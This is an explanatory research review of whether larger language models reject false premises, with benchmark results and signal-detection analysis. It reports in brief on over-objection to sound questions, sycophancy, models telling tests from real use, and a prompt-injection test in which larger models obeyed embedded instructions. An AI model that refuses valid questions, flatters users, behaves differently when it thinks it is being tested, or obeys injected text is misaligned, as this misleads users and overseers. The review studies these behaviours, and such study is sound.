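# Do larger language models more readily reject implausible or false premises?

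## What is a false premise, and why might a model's size matter?

A false premise is an untrue statement that a question or a text takes for granted. For example, "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes. People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions like this, sometimes as a trick and sometimes because they believe the premise. A model can point out the mistake or answer as if the premise were true. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) quotes one early model's reply that the sun has one eye.

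Developers have made language models far larger since then, which raises the question of whether larger models accept false premises less often. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a model for information. It also matters to people who deliberately give a model an invented scenario for a forecast or an experiment, because a model that rejected every unlikely premise would be of little use to them.

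### How developers build a language model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and should give most of the probability to "Paris". Training adjusts the model over an enormous collection of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01.

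This measure does not depend on whether the text is true. Web text is full of errors, jokes and novels, and a good predictor has to predict those too. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that predicting human writing differs from most tasks people want models to do, and that a model does well at those tasks only as far as learning to predict text happens to teach them.

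A model's scale is its size, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, or by the amount of computation used to train it. The two measures can rank models differently, because a developer can train a small model on more text. McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger when its training used more computation, whether from more parameters or more data. They warn that such comparisons can mislead when the models come from different families.

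Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models, though outsiders can still estimate the training computation. Models of very different sizes can also perform similarly. According to the same chapter, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The clearest evidence about scale therefore comes from models of different sizes within one family.

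Language models are trained in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the long first stage pre-training and the model it produces the base model. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it may answer a question or follow it with another question, as if continuing a list. Developers then train it further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and good responses. Preference training pushes the model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers.

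The Olmo family is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens before some shorter finishing stages. The developers turned these into Instruct models, which reply directly, and Think models, which reason first. Both kinds went through instruction tuning, then preference training on contrasting responses, then reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers (often ones that a program can check). Researchers can use such a family to compare sizes under roughly the same training recipe, or to compare recipes at one size. However, the developers deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning examples into the later training of the base models, so a modern base model is not quite a pure predictor of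 text that people happened to write.

A language model's prior is the set of probabilities it has from training, before it receives a prompt (the text a user gives it). A prior is sharp when it puts most of its probability on a few possibilities. Conditioning a model means giving it some text and reading off what it predicts will come next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as inference about the world, which Bayes' rule makes precise. On this view, the model infers what circumstances would most probably have produced the text and predicts from there. Its only evidence is the text itself, so a headline in the prompt is evidence that somebody wrote a headline, which could be a fake.

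### Three kinds of premise

In logic, a premise is a statement offered to support a conclusion. In work on language models, the word covers anything a reader has to start from, stated or not. Linguists have a narrower term, presupposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) defines as information that speakers mark by their wording as taken for granted. For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them.

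Presuppositions are easy to miss because they usually survive when a sentence becomes a question or a denial. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" and "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" both still assume that somebody stole the tarts. A listener often goes along with the assumption, adding it to what everyone in the conversation accepts. Linguists call this accommodation, and they call it presupposition failure when the assumption is known to be false.

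Hu and colleagues check a question for false premises by writing the claims it assumes as triples of subject, predicate and object. The question about the sun asks how many eyes it has, so it assumes the triple (sun, has property, eye), which is false. "Does the sun have eyes?" doesn't assume that triple, and a plain "no" answers it. Their collection also includes false premises that aren't about nature, as in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" and "How to sit down while walking?"

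An implausible premise is a statement to which the model gives a low probability, but it may still be true. For example, a model's training text might end in June, and in October a user might paste in an accurate news report that a head of government has resigned. Even if nothing in the training text suggested the resignation, the model would be wrong to "correct" the user. McKenzie and colleagues raise this worry about models that developers do not keep up to date, because such models have to take new facts from the prompt.

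A counterfactual premise is a statement known to be false that somebody asks the reader to suppose, or that a text presents as true. In one task that McKenzie and colleagues describe, the prompt redefines π as 462. The first digit of π is then 4, and a model that answers 3 has not done what the user wanted. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) also alters familiar tasks, to help separate general skill from memory, because the ordinary version of a task is probably the most common one in the training text.

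The same sentence can be a different kind of premise in different contexts. For example, "The sun has eyes" is a false premise in a sincere question but an acceptable one in a bedtime story.

### What a model can do with a premise

Another question from Hu and colleagues is whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. A model can correct the premise by replying that tigers don't lay eggs, decline to answer, or answer as if the premise were true and say that the tiger's egg is bigger. If the user has asked it to imagine egg-laying tigers, it can suppose the premise and reason about how large the eggs would be. It can also play along because it treats the text as fiction or as a test.

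A single reply often doesn't show why a model accepted a false premise. A model that compares the eggs may lack the fact that tigers don't lay eggs, or it may have that fact and fail to use it. When Hu and colleagues asked several models directly whether tigers lay eggs, models that had just compared the eggs answered no. The model may also have treated the question as a riddle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this explanation some support, noting that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

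Studies differ in how they score replies to false premises. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as judge, which gives 1 to a reply that corrects the false presupposition, rejects it or reframes the question, and 0 to a reply that continues as if it were true. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, also treats declining to answer as appropriate. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) sort replies into agree, disagree and neutral. They also vary how strongly the user's query presupposes the claim, across five levels, from an open question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting it.

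Objecting to a question's premise helps only when the premise is false. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions have true presuppositions, while many test sets contain far too many false ones. If, hypothetically, 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and a model objects to 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it makes 45 correct objections and 95 wrong ones. The same model would score 90% on a test made up only of false-premise questions, which would hide its wrong objections. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* guards against this by including 150 ordinary, answerable questions alongside its 110 false-premise questions.

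A model can also be good at one response and bad at another. A model that catches every mistake in a user's question might refuse to suppose, when asked, that π is 462, while one that will suppose anything on request might also accept a question's false assumption that tigers lay eggs. So "larger models reject more" could mean that they correct more errors, decline more questions, disbelieve more true reports, or refuse more hypotheticals. Of these, only correcting more errors is clearly an improvement, and only if false alarms don't increase too.

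### Why size might help, and why it might not

The simplest reason to expect size to matter is that a larger model stores more knowledge and so should detect more errors. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects earlier estimates that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. At the low end of that range, the larger Olmo model could store 64 billion bits and the smaller one 14 billion.

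Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall more directly. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked the details against databases of published work. Across 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it turns up in training text. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants that they fitted to the data. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality.

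That curve suggests that size should help more with false premises about less familiar topics. On very common topics, small models are already near the top of the curve, so extra size adds little. Even a small model has probably learned that tigers do not lay eggs. This is an extrapolation, because references are a narrow kind of fact, and a model may have a fact without using it. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) go further, hypothesizing that larger models develop a more robust internal picture of the world, against which they can check new information in the prompt.

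Larger models may have firmer expectations as well as more knowledge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reason that larger models presumably have stronger priors, which would be harder to override. McKenzie and colleagues likewise propose a strong prior as one possible reason for a larger model to neglect its prompt. Strong priors help when a question is about the sun's eyes, but they are a hindrance with the October resignation or with π as 462. Samsami and colleagues also consider the possibility that a large model seems hard to fool because it ignores any hints in the prompt.

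Greater size could also make a model more likely to accept a false premise. In-context learning means picking up a task or rule from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. If larger models are better at it, they may be easier to mislead when the prompt lays out a false premise clearly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Context Misleads* that a model that learns better from its prompt may also be more likely to follow misleading rules there.

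Whether a model is wrong to follow a prompt that contradicts what it has learned depends on the test. Wei and colleagues show a model examples with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative". They treat following the swap as a sign of ability, and a model that followed it perfectly would score 0% against the true labels. Li and colleagues also give a model several consistent examples of a rule that contradicts what it has learned, but they count the textbook answer as correct, because the prompt's wording hints that the rule is only somebody's personal theory.

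Better reading comprehension could also help a model pick up such hints. It might then accept a premise introduced by "suppose" but correct the premise of an earnest question about tigers' eggs. A large model with that skill would reject more premises in earnest questions and fewer in hypotheticals, so an average over both could show no effect of size.

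## Do larger models correct questions that rest on false premises?

Larger models are better than smaller ones at telling false premises from true ones when researchers have trained them to do so. Without that training, a larger model often objects to a false premise no more than a smaller one does, even when it has learned the fact needed to correct it.

### Training models to spot false premises

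The clearest early evidence that size helps comes from FalseQA, the 2023 collection that includes the question about tigers' eggs. Hu and colleagues had twenty people write 2,365 questions with obviously false premises, then change each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". Both questions in a pair have the same style, so a model can't easily pass by learning how trick questions are usually worded.

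The models mainly failed by not using knowledge they had. Bloom, OPT, Jurassic-1 and GPT-3, each with about 175 billion parameters, compared tigers' eggs with chickens' eggs despite having the knowledge that tigers don't lay any. MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, answered that tigers do lay eggs, so in this case the smallest model seems to have lacked the fact that the larger ones failed to use. But MACAW also failed to use knowledge it had on another question. It correctly denied that Faustus and Hamlet are Chinese classics, but picked Faustus when asked which of these Chinese classics it liked best.

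Hu and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to sort the questions into those with false premises and those with true ones. Guessing would score 50%. OPT's score rose from 65.1% with 350 million parameters to 71.2% with 1.3 billion and 73.7% with 2.7 billion. MACAW's rose from 76.7% in its "Large" version, which has under a billion parameters, to 82.6% with 3 billion and 86.6% with 11 billion. Without this training, even an OPT model with 66 billion parameters scored only 51.9% when given four pairs of examples in its prompt.

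### Noticing a false premise and being willing to object

Before this training, MACAW-11B corrected only 8.7% of the questions with false premises. The model may have been unable to tell the two kinds of question apart, or it may have been able to but hardly ever objected to anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these explanations.

The method supposes that each question has a suspicion score inside the model, that false premises score higher on average, and that the model objects when the score passes a threshold. If the scores for both kinds of question follow normal curves with the same spread, two rates are enough to work out the rest. The hit rate H is the share of false premises that the model objects to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of true premises that it objects to. Then

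d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and it is 0 for a model that can't tell them apart. The threshold, c, is 0 when it lies midway between the averages and positive when the model is reluctant to object.

Hu and colleagues report recall, which is the hit rate H, and precision P, the share of objections that were right. Since FalseQA has equal numbers of questions with true and false premises, P = H / (H + F), where F is the false-alarm rate, so F = H(1 − P) / P. Untuned MACAW-11B had a recall of 8.7% and a precision of 91.5%, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.087 × 0.085 / 0.915, or about 0.8%. After tuning on all the training pairs, recall was 88.8% and precision 85.9%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 14.6%.

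| MACAW-11B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8.7% | 0.8% | 1.05 | 1.88 |
| After full tuning | 88.8% | 14.6% | 2.27 | −0.08 |

Tuning improved the model's sensitivity, but the change in its threshold for objecting raised the hit rate more. With the new threshold and the original sensitivity of 1.05, the model would have objected to about 73% of false premises and about 33% of true ones. Most of the original failure to object to false premises therefore came from the high threshold.

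The untuned figures are rough because they come from only 100 randomly sampled pairs, whose answers the researchers read by hand. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% is less than one question in that sample. If the true rate were 2%, d′ would be about 0.69 instead of 1.05, though the threshold would still be very high, at about 1.7. The two rows also measure slightly different things. The researchers looked for rebuttals in the untuned model's ordinary answers, while the tuned model labelled each question as tricky or true before answering.

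By the same calculation, sensitivity in the sorting test rose from 0.79 to 1.31 between the smallest and largest tuned OPT models, and from 1.47 to 2.21 between the smallest and largest MACAW models. The thresholds of all four were close to the midpoint. After tuning, every model objected about as often as it should, and the larger ones were better at identifying which questions warranted an objection.

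A high hit rate can be misleading, because a model that catches most false premises may also flag many sound questions. With no examples in its prompt, one version of GPT-3 flagged 98.5% of the false premises in FalseQA, but its overall accuracy was 53.2%, so it must have judged only about 8% of the sound questions correctly. Hu and colleagues also found that fully tuned MACAW-11B wrongly flagged 12.6% of questions from an ordinary test. Mixing ordinary questions into the training cut this error rate to 1.4%, and the model still caught 85.6% of the false premises.

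### Early tests without special training

Researchers found a much smaller effect of size in models without this kind of tuning. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions about the world. A quarter of them have false premises. For example, "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" assumes that he played, but he wasn't allowed to. A reply to such a question earned credit only if it pointed out the mistake.

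Google's T5 and PaLM models, from 770 million to 540 billion parameters, corrected between 0.0% and 1.6% of false premises when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The larger models had more knowledge. Given a few example questions and answers, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM correctly answered 11.2% of questions with sound premises, and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM answered 26.3%. Their accuracy on questions with false premises was 0.0% and 0.8%.

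Under the strictest scoring, ChatGPT corrected 42.7% of the false premises and GPT-4 corrected 33.9%. Under scoring that allowed minor errors elsewhere in the reply, ChatGPT corrected 55.6% and GPT-4 corrected 66.9%. Vu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably trained its models to handle such questions. They also found that several models could rebut a false premise if the prompt told them to check for one first. Scores near zero therefore don't rule out a benefit from size, because even a model that is good at detecting false premises will correct almost none of them if its threshold for objecting is high enough.

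People's real mistakes are often subtler than the blatant false premises in FalseQA. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false presuppositions in about 25% of them. One person asked how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that both forces act on the same object. People who searched the web for evidence scored 70.9 out of 100 at detecting such mistakes, compared with 67.1 for the best automatic system that had to find its own evidence. The trained detection systems all used RoBERTa, an older language model, so their scores can't be used to compare model sizes. The scores do show that a model could fail on questions like these simply because the premise is hard to check.

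Najoung Kim and colleagues published another early set, (QA)², in 2023. It contains questions with doubtful assumptions, such as when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 later did better on it than GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

### AbstentionBench

Those later tests were part of *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far. It combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and tested 20 models on them. Some of these questions have false premises. Others have unknown, subjective or out-of-date answers, leave out necessary details, or don't make clear what the user wants. The datasets also include questions that a model should answer.

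Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention. Such replies include "I don't know", a request for more detail and a correction of the premise. A small language model judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Size made almost no difference to the average recall of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which was 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters had the best average, 0.71, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. On most datasets the models rarely abstained from questions they should have answered, so their usual mistake, like untuned MACAW's, was to object too seldom.

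Llama 3.1 8B did worst on questions with false premises, a group that includes FalseQA and (QA)². Its recall was 0.53 on this group and between 0.69 and 0.95 on the other five. In one example, the researchers asked OLMo 7B when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and it replied that he began it in 1938.

However, the comparison of sizes averages over all the datasets, so it could hide a benefit on false premises if larger models did worse elsewhere. This is a realistic possibility, because models with higher accuracy tended to abstain more often on maths problems with missing information but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. Errors in the labels could also hide differences. An audit of AbstentionBench in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found several labels hard to defend. The same paper reports that abstention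 scores differed by only a few points between models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and that what the model had learned to distinguish in training mattered more.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared stages of training, using the Tülu 3 models, whose developers started from Llama 3.1 and released a copy after each stage. Average recall changed as follows:

| Training stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
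|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Meta's own Instruct version, for comparison | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The larger Tülu model scored 15 points higher than the smaller one, while Meta's own post-trained versions of the same two base models showed almost no gap. Whether size appears to help can therefore depend on post-training. However, Tülu's training data included examples from one of the collections in AbstentionBench, which may have raised the scores of both Tülu models.

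The gains were also uneven. Tülu's training made the models worse at abstaining when the question left out necessary context, and their performance on these questions fell sharply during instruction tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of that kind.

Training models to reason reduced abstention further. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 model, and from 0.71 to 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose in both cases, so the reasoning training had otherwise worked.

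In one test, s1.1 was asked to calculate how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the researchers had removed the necessary measurements from the problem. The model's reasoning included a remark that the ladder's length was missing, but it then tried various lengths and chose one of the multiple-choice answers. Such remarks were common in both models' reasoning, and confident final answers often followed. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described when not to answer raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

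### The gap between having knowledge and using it

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether models are less confident when a question has a false premise. It used 500 sound questions and 500 flawed ones from CREPE, on five instruction-tuned models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. It measured the chance that a model was less confident on a randomly chosen flawed question than on a randomly chosen sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.58, so their confidence was almost no use for detecting flawed questions. The largest model scored 0.58, barely better than the rest.

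The models did contain some relevant information. Wagner trained a simple classifier on their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a question, and it scored between 0.69 and 0.73. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.59, so the activations held more than clues from the wording. There was little sign that larger models held more of this information. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the scores were 0.69, 0.71 and 0.71 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, and Wagner does not assume the pattern continues at 70 billion parameters and beyond.

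Prompting the models to look for false assumptions made them object more often without making them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.47. In one case it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones.

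Wagner then let the activation classifier decide which questions would get the special prompt. Llama now challenged 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones, which raises d′ to about 0.88. This is good evidence that the model had information it wasn't using. That d′ is still far below the 2.27 that MACAW reached on FalseQA after tuning, probably in part because mistakes on Reddit are subtler than those in FalseQA, such as the claim that Edison wrote software.

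The gap also appears when the evidence is in the prompt. In a test described in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Ministral 3B was given a passage in which many of the Scottish Labour party's key figures had not returned to parliament, and was asked whose key figures had returned. Parts of the model's internal computation strongly favoured abstaining, but the computation as a whole slightly favoured answering, and the model answered.

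Reasoning models can fail to reject a flawed problem even when they are able to explain the flaw. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five of them maths problems with missing, ambiguous or unrealistic conditions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. Some models reasoned in circles until they reached their length limit. When the researchers interrupted this reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained on more than half of those problems, and could often explain what was wrong. The models were less confident in "I don't know" on the problems where they failed to abstain than on those where they eventually did.

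A model may accept a false premise it could have caught for other reasons, including sycophancy (agreeing with a view because the user holds it). The format of the test also affects how often models reject faulty questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a test in which some questions no longer had a correct option. Seven of eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) still answered 87% to 100% of those questions, at every size from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Adding an explicit "none" option made every model in the study answer fewer of them, but nearly all the models also rejected more questions that did have a correct answer.

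### Are less probable premises easier to reject?

If a model checks premises against its prior, it should reject a far-fetched falsehood more often than an ordinary-sounding one. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested this with 1,104 German prompts, each of which falsely presupposed that a politician had appeared at another party's conference. The politician did something normal in the more probable scenarios, such as giving a speech, and something unlikely in the improbable ones, such as singing karaoke or performing a magic show.

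GPT-4o rejected 73.7% of the probable scenarios and 94.3% of the improbable ones. Llama 3 8B also rejected improbable scenarios more often, but it rejected only 19.7% of them and 11.4% of the probable ones. Mistral 7B rejected just 2.4% of all the false premises, too few for the researchers to compare probable and improbable scenarios.

Both scenarios in each pair were false and had nearly the same wording, so the difference within a model probably reflects how likely the scenario seemed. GPT-4o was more sensitive to this than Llama. It also rejected premises more often when the two parties were far apart politically. It rejected 91.4% of premises about the Left party and the right-wing AfD, compared with 69.7% of those about the Left and the centre-left SPD.

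These results fit the idea that a model with firmer expectations rejects unlikely premises more readily, but they are weak evidence about size because the models come from different developers and were trained differently. Sieker and colleagues also included no prompts with true premises, so GPT-4o's high rejection rate could come partly from being more willing to object in general, and the study cannot show whether the model would wrongly reject a true report of a politician singing karaoke.

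### Why FalseQA and AbstentionBench can both be right

FalseQA and AbstentionBench seem to reach different conclusions about size because they measure different things. For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same examples of when to object, which gave the models similar thresholds for objecting. Differences in accuracy then mostly reflected how well each model could tell false premises from true ones, which larger models did better. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models as their developers had released them, so a larger model's extra knowledge could raise its recall only if its developers had also trained it to object.

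The two studies also cover different model sizes. The largest model Hu and colleagues tuned had 11 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama in AbstentionBench has 8 billion. Extra parameters probably help less in that range when the topic is familiar, as Smith and colleagues' recall results suggest. Neither Hu and colleagues nor AbstentionBench tests obscure premises separately, and size could matter more for those.

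Other comparisons within a model family suggest that larger models abstain more reliably when the training or the prompt already encourages abstention. In the maths tests by Liu and colleagues, the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply. Correct abstention rose from 21.1% to 37.0% between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of one reasoning model, and from 47.2% to 54.2% between the 8-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen3. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about what a robot sees, found that larger models abstained more reliably within the Qwen families but not across models from different developers.

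The Tülu models are the most direct evidence for this explanation because they differ in size but went through the same stages of training. The larger model was 5 points ahead as a base model and 15 points ahead after the final stage. The extra parameters helped more once the model had learned when to object, although Meta's results with the same base models show that a small model can learn to abstain as often as a large one.

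## Why did larger models do worse on some tests of unusual premises?

Models should object when a question has a false premise, but researchers have also tested whether they accept an unusual premise when told to, such as a new value for π. In 2022, larger models did worse than smaller ones on several of these tests, probably partly because they had learned the usual answers better without improving as much at following instructions to depart from them. But a leading model from 2026 gets almost every question right on the test that redefines π and other symbols.

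### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models do better at most tasks. When performance on a task instead gets worse as models get larger, researchers call it inverse scaling. In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find examples. Contestants submitted 99 sets of test questions over two rounds, and 11 of the sets won $5,000 each. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because the entries hadn't shown convincingly that the failures would matter in real use.

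Contestants tested their questions on GPT-3, which came in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The organisers then ran the entries on other families, including OPT from Meta, Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, and some unreleased models from Anthropic. Contestants had no access to the DeepMind and Anthropic models, so they couldn't choose questions those models happened to get wrong. Most of the models were base models, but some families were trained further on people's ratings of responses.

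We can't tell from the contest how common inverse scaling is, because the contestants were looking for it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea, because it found inverse scaling on 7.7% of the problems in ordinary benchmarks. Asking for short answers reduced the effect on those problems, which suggests a different cause from those proposed for the prize tasks.

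Three of the winning tasks bear most directly on premises: Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Redefine. Each question has two possible answers, and the model doesn't have to write either of them. The organisers took the probability that the model gave to each answer and worked out the right answer's share of the total:

share = p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong)]

The model gets the question right if this share is above one half. For example, a model that gives "4" a probability of 0.02 and "3" a probability of 0.03 has a share of 40% and gets the question wrong, even though it gave 95% of its probability to other continuations. Guessing would score 50%. A model can't earn credit by objecting to the instruction, because that isn't one of the options.

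### Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Redefine

In Resisting Correction, the prompt instructs the model to repeat its input and includes examples of sentences copied correctly. The model must then copy a sentence with something odd in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions.", without changing "prios" to "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. OPT, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM showed signs of recovery at larger sizes, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model did better than its smallest.

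The decline was steeper in two families given further training: a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on highly rated responses, and a set of preference-trained models from Anthropic. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, since such training is meant to make models better at following instructions. Raters probably prefer correct spelling, which could be part of the reason, but the contest didn't test that. The organisers also didn't use the dialogue format intended for the Anthropic models, which may have affected the results.

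A Memo Trap prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow", which normally ends in "fonder". Most model families got steadily worse with size. OPT and PaLM improved slightly at the top of their ranges, but both still scored above 50% at their smallest size and below 50% at their largest. Two early versions of GPT-4 also scored below 50%, and one of them did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues note a weakness in the task, since a model that starts with the famous word might go on to add a new ending.

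Redefine includes the question in which π is redefined as 462 and the model must give its first digit. In another question, the model must treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1. The results were noisy, but the largest model in every family scored lower than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, and the largest scored 50% or less in more than half of the families.

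### Did larger models rely too much on what they had learned?

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on these three tasks to strong priors, which would make larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that with no instruction a small model gives "fonder" 20 times the probability of "heavy", while a large model gives it 2,000 times the probability. An instruction then multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 100 in the small model and by 1,000 in the large one. The small model now favours "heavy" by 5 to 1, but the large model still favours "fonder" by 2 to 1. The large model scores lower even though the instruction multiplied its odds by ten times as much. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that larger models respond less to the prompt. Their preference for the expected word may have grown faster than their response to instructions.

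Tests of Anthropic's base models at different points in their training provide some of the best evidence for strong priors. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the larger models improved at first and then got worse with more training text, while smaller models mostly kept improving. Each comparison tracked a model of fixed size, so the late decline must come from something the larger models learned. Memorisation is a plausible cause. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which models ten times larger had memorised roughly 19% more of their training data.

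A similar problem appears in computer code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), by Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, tested how models continued Python programs that had swapped the meanings of two built-in functions. Larger models were more likely to prefer code that would normally be right but that the swap had made wrong.

However, larger models don't rely more on every kind of prior. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much base models rely on word frequency, about the simplest prior a model can have. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, this reliance fell to about a quarter each time the width of the model's internal representations doubled. It also fell after further training in 12 of 13 cases. A famous quotation may still influence a larger model more, because recognising one requires context.

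The contest's fourth "strong prior" task, Prompt Injection, doesn't fit the explanation well. Its prompt tells the model to copy or capitalise some sentences without obeying any instructions in them, and the last sentence is an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. Beyond a certain size, larger models were less likely to copy that sentence as told. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at following instructions and so followed the wrong one. That would be a failure to choose correctly between two parts of the prompt.

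### The distractor explanation and U-shaped scaling

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation. It suggests that each prize task contains an easier "distractor" task that a model can do by mistake. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task and so gets the real one wrong. A large model can do the real task and ignore the distractor. Performance therefore falls as models get larger and then rises again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

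Another winning task, Hindsight Neglect, fits this account well. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, a man has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet was still a bad one, but it is easy to answer the simpler question of whether he came out ahead instead. PaLM scored 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, which is close to guessing, then 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion.

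The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. With PaLM included, four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling, six were U-shaped and one improved steadily with size. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on the three tasks about premises, with the original prompt and with a worked example added.

| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
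|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction, original | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction, one example added | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Memo Trap, original | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, one example added | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Redefine, original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one example added | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |

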